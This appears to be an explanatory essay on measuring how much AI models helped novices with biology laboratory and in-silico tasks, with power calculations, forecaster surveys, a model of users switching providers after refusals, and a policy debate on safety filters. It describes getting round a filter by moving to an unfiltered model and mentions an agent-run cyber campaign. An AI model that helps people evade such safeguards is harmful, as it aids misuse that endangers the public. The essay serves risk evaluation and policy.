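*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, run in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

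All participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were to measure out tiny volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure the RNA in a sample. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours in all) and could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to work out the method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

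The main measure was whether a person completed the three central tasks, which were growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus.

| | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) |

Neither difference was statistically significant. But people with models succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

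### What the trial could detect

Only nine people completed the central tasks. If two more people in the first group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8 per cent, so the result doesn't establish that models are useless.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will find a significant difference if a real one of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90 per cent power, but they expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to succeed, or about 14 and 31 people. The tasks turned out to be far harder than that. At the success rate they actually observed with the internet alone, the trial had the following power:

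| If models really multiplied the odds of success by | The success rate would rise from 6.6% to | Chance that the trial would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.3% | 36% |
| 3 | 17.4% | 73% |

With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed at least 13 for a significant difference, so the trial would have missed a doubling of the success rate almost two times out of three. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, it would have needed roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as it had.

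After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They assumed that AI help has broadly similar effects on related tasks, so the many successes at growing cells inform the estimate for tasks that few people completed. They estimated that people with AI models were about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the assumptions hold, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62.

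For the three central tasks together, novices with AI models were an estimated 1.32 times as likely to succeed as those with only the internet, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 of 1,000 novices succeeded with only the internet, the best estimate is that 87 would succeed in the same laboratory with AI models, with an interval from 45 to 155. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make novices five times as successful at laboratory work, but it is weak evidence that they had no effect.

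### Larger gains on written tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models from the same period. The researchers, from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, sometimes with AI models and sometimes without. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, either with AI models or without. The longest tasks had a 13-hour limit.

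Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in the two groups. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4 (17 ÷ 5), which is still a large gain. On three of the four sets that experts had also attempted, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't using the models as well as they could have.

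Most of the written answers came from just ten people, and another ten might have done better or worse. But people with models did better on seven of the eight sets, and the effect is too large and consistent for the choice of people alone to explain it.

### Why written tasks and laboratory work disagree

In the one exception among the eight sets, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, and the two groups scored about the same, 58 per cent without models and 53 per cent with them. This may be because much of a model's value lies in finding the right information quickly. If so, its advantage should shrink when people already have the information or have plenty of time to look for it, and the internet group in the laboratory had eight weeks. Hong and colleagues found that people with models asked for materials for the DNA task sooner, though they were no quicker to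 ask for the right ones.

Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging by eye whether they are healthy. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

A beginner also can't easily tell when a model is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. A mistake that would lose one mark on a written test can waste days in the lab. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of uplift among trained biologists, so the weak result for novices offers little reassurance about graduate students.

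Neither kind of study measures the risk of an attack directly. Making a working weapon takes much more than a correct written answer, so written tests probably exaggerate the danger. The laboratory trial could overstate or understate it. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they simplified some of the tasks. But 40 per cent of the people with models never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, and nobody could study the tasks outside the sessions, a limit that a determined attacker would not face.

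### Newer models and cyberattacks

No laboratory trial with models released in 2026 appears to have been published. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which cover planning on paper. In the model's April 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that it gave biologists with PhD-level training 16 hours to write a full laboratory procedure for a difficult virology task. Graders checked each procedure for 18 errors, any of which would have made it fail.

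| Help available | Participants | Average number of critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six people who had only the internet, but nobody wrote a complete procedure. Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 errors notable. The groups were small and worked under different conditions. People with Opus 4.5 made fewer errors than people with the newer Opus 4.6, perhaps because they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. If an extra day can matter that much, the gap of 2.3 errors between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is only rough evidence of progress.

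For cyber misuse, there seems to be no randomised trial of how much AI helps people. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares one novice, who used an AI agent on a rebuilt version of a hacking competition, with the previous year's 29 competitors. One person's success could reflect talent or luck. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compares people who used AI in a live 24-hour contest with AI agents working alone, which can't show how well the same people would have done without AI.

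This gap is surprising, because a cyber trial would be much easier to run than a biological one. Researchers could randomly assign people to attack a simulated network with or without a model, and would need no laboratory. The gap also matters less than it would in biology. When an agent carries out most of an attack itself, tests of the agent and records of real campaigns, such as the one Anthropic disclosed in 2025, show much of what an uplift trial would measure.

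### Why real-world outcomes say little

At least for weapons, nobody can measure how much AI help adds to the risk by waiting to see whether attacks increase. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median estimate was a 0.3 per cent chance that humans would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage.

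Suppose AI doubled that yearly risk to 0.6 per cent. The chance of a decade without such an outbreak would be

- 0.997¹⁰ ≈ 97 per cent at the lower risk
- 0.994¹⁰ ≈ 94 per cent at the doubled risk

Ten years without a catastrophe would be almost as likely if AI had doubled the risk as if it had not, so a regulator could learn almost nothing about AI's effect from such a period.

Researchers also can't compare this world with one that has no AI models, or one where the models have no safeguards. If no attack happens, the filters may have stopped one, or nobody may have tried. Providers can count the requests they block, but they can't tell how many of the people who sent them would have gone on to do harm. They also can't count the misuse they fail to notice. James Zhang, who compared how companies describe attackers, writes that estimates of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is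 often hard to establish.

Cyberattacks are common enough that statistics are more useful for studying them than for studying catastrophic misuse. But the number of successful attacks also changes as defenders use AI, companies change their security, and criminals respond to prices and policing. A rise in break-ins after a model's release could therefore have several causes, and a fall wouldn't prove that the model was harmless.

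### When a blocked user tries another model

When Anthropic described its early trials, it argued that researchers should compare a model with the most accessible alternative, which it took to be the internet. Today, when a filter blocks someone's request, the most accessible alternative is another company's model. Zhang and colleagues note that a refusal may prompt determined users to look elsewhere. No study seems to have measured how often they do, so the figures below are invented.

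Suppose 100 people a year seriously seek dangerous help, spread evenly over five providers with equally capable models. A filter blocks 90 per cent of those who try it, and 80 per cent of the people it blocks try one other model. They choose an unfiltered one if they can. If only one provider has a filter, it blocks 18 of its 20 attackers, but 14.4 of them get help elsewhere. The filter has stopped

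18 × (1 − 0.8) = 3.6 people.

| Providers with filters | People who still get help | People stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| One of five | 96.4 | 3.6 |
| Four of five | 85.6 | 14.4 |
| All five | 17.2 | 82.8 |
| All five, but an equally capable open-weight model has none | 82 | 18 |

The provider's own records would show 90 per cent of attempts blocked throughout. But most of the benefit comes when the last provider adds filters, because people blocked by the other four then no longer have an easy place to go. Requiring filters at all providers can therefore achieve far more than having them at only four. A company that calls its own filter pointless because its rivals have none may well be right, but its argument supports a rule that covers every provider.

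The calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of the common rule. If 80 per cent of people carried on after every refusal until they had tried all five models, about 29 would get help instead of 17. Filters may also share a weakness, and the full benefit lasts only as long as open-weight models lag behind. On the other hand, the calculation doesn't count the benefit of forcing an attacker to settle for a much weaker model, which gives less help.

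Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but misleading answers might deter attackers better than refusals, because attackers wouldn't know they needed to try something else. This would be a bad remedy. Where a filter flags hundreds of innocent people for every attacker, the misleading answers would mostly go to students and scientists, some of whom might act on them.

### Whether to wait for proof

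One reading of this evidence is that controls have gone further than the proof of harm justifies. The only large laboratory trial found no significant benefit for novices, though experts had expected one. The median forecaster in the survey by Parry and colleagues predicted success rates of 12 per cent with the internet and 27 per cent with models. Virologists were even less accurate, predicting 30 and 40 per cent. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk and only nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Meanwhile, the drawbacks of safeguards are certain and immediate. Biologists lost access to much of what Claude Fable 5 could do because of a danger that no experiment had demonstrated. If officials accept that a risk is serious whenever nobody can rule it out, providers could justify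 almost any restriction.

The other reading is that waiting for proof is unwise when models improve faster than researchers can test them. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the laboratory trial, writes in a METR post (2026) that four new frontier models appeared during the trial. A team of four worked on it for more than a year, and the results came out six months after the last session. By June 2026 Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is a company's judgement about its own product, and it concerns attackers the trial didn't study, but a trial of 2025 models can't refute it.

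Righetti also points out that classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that starts building safeguards only after a trial has found a danger will be late. Using them early also lets the company find and reduce false alarms while the stakes are lower. These arguments support developing a filter early more strongly than switching it on for every user, and Righetti treats the two decisions separately.

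The forecasters' answers give some idea of what is at stake. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent of novices succeeded with models and 5 per cent without. The median estimate of the yearly outbreak risk then rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. If each outbreak killed 100,000 people, the increase would amount to

0.004 × 100,000 = 400 expected deaths a year.

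The forecasters who made these guesses had just misjudged the trial. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk below 0.005 per cent and another quarter put it above 1 per cent. They expected only 7 per cent of novices with access to AI models to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026.

On balance, the case for precaution is stronger for weapons, where a mistake could be irreversible and a well-designed filter barely affects most users. It is weaker where a filter blocks working scientists, and providers should still look for better evidence. Righetti proposes a laboratory trial about every six months, covering several models at once. The first cost $1.9 million, so two a year would cost about $3.8 million, a small sum for the leading companies to share. To produce informative results, the trials would probably need more participants than last time, or a measure of success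 that more participants can reach. Righetti adds that companies should consider beforehand which results would make them act. His schedule suits hosted models, but for an open-weight model the trial has to happen before release.
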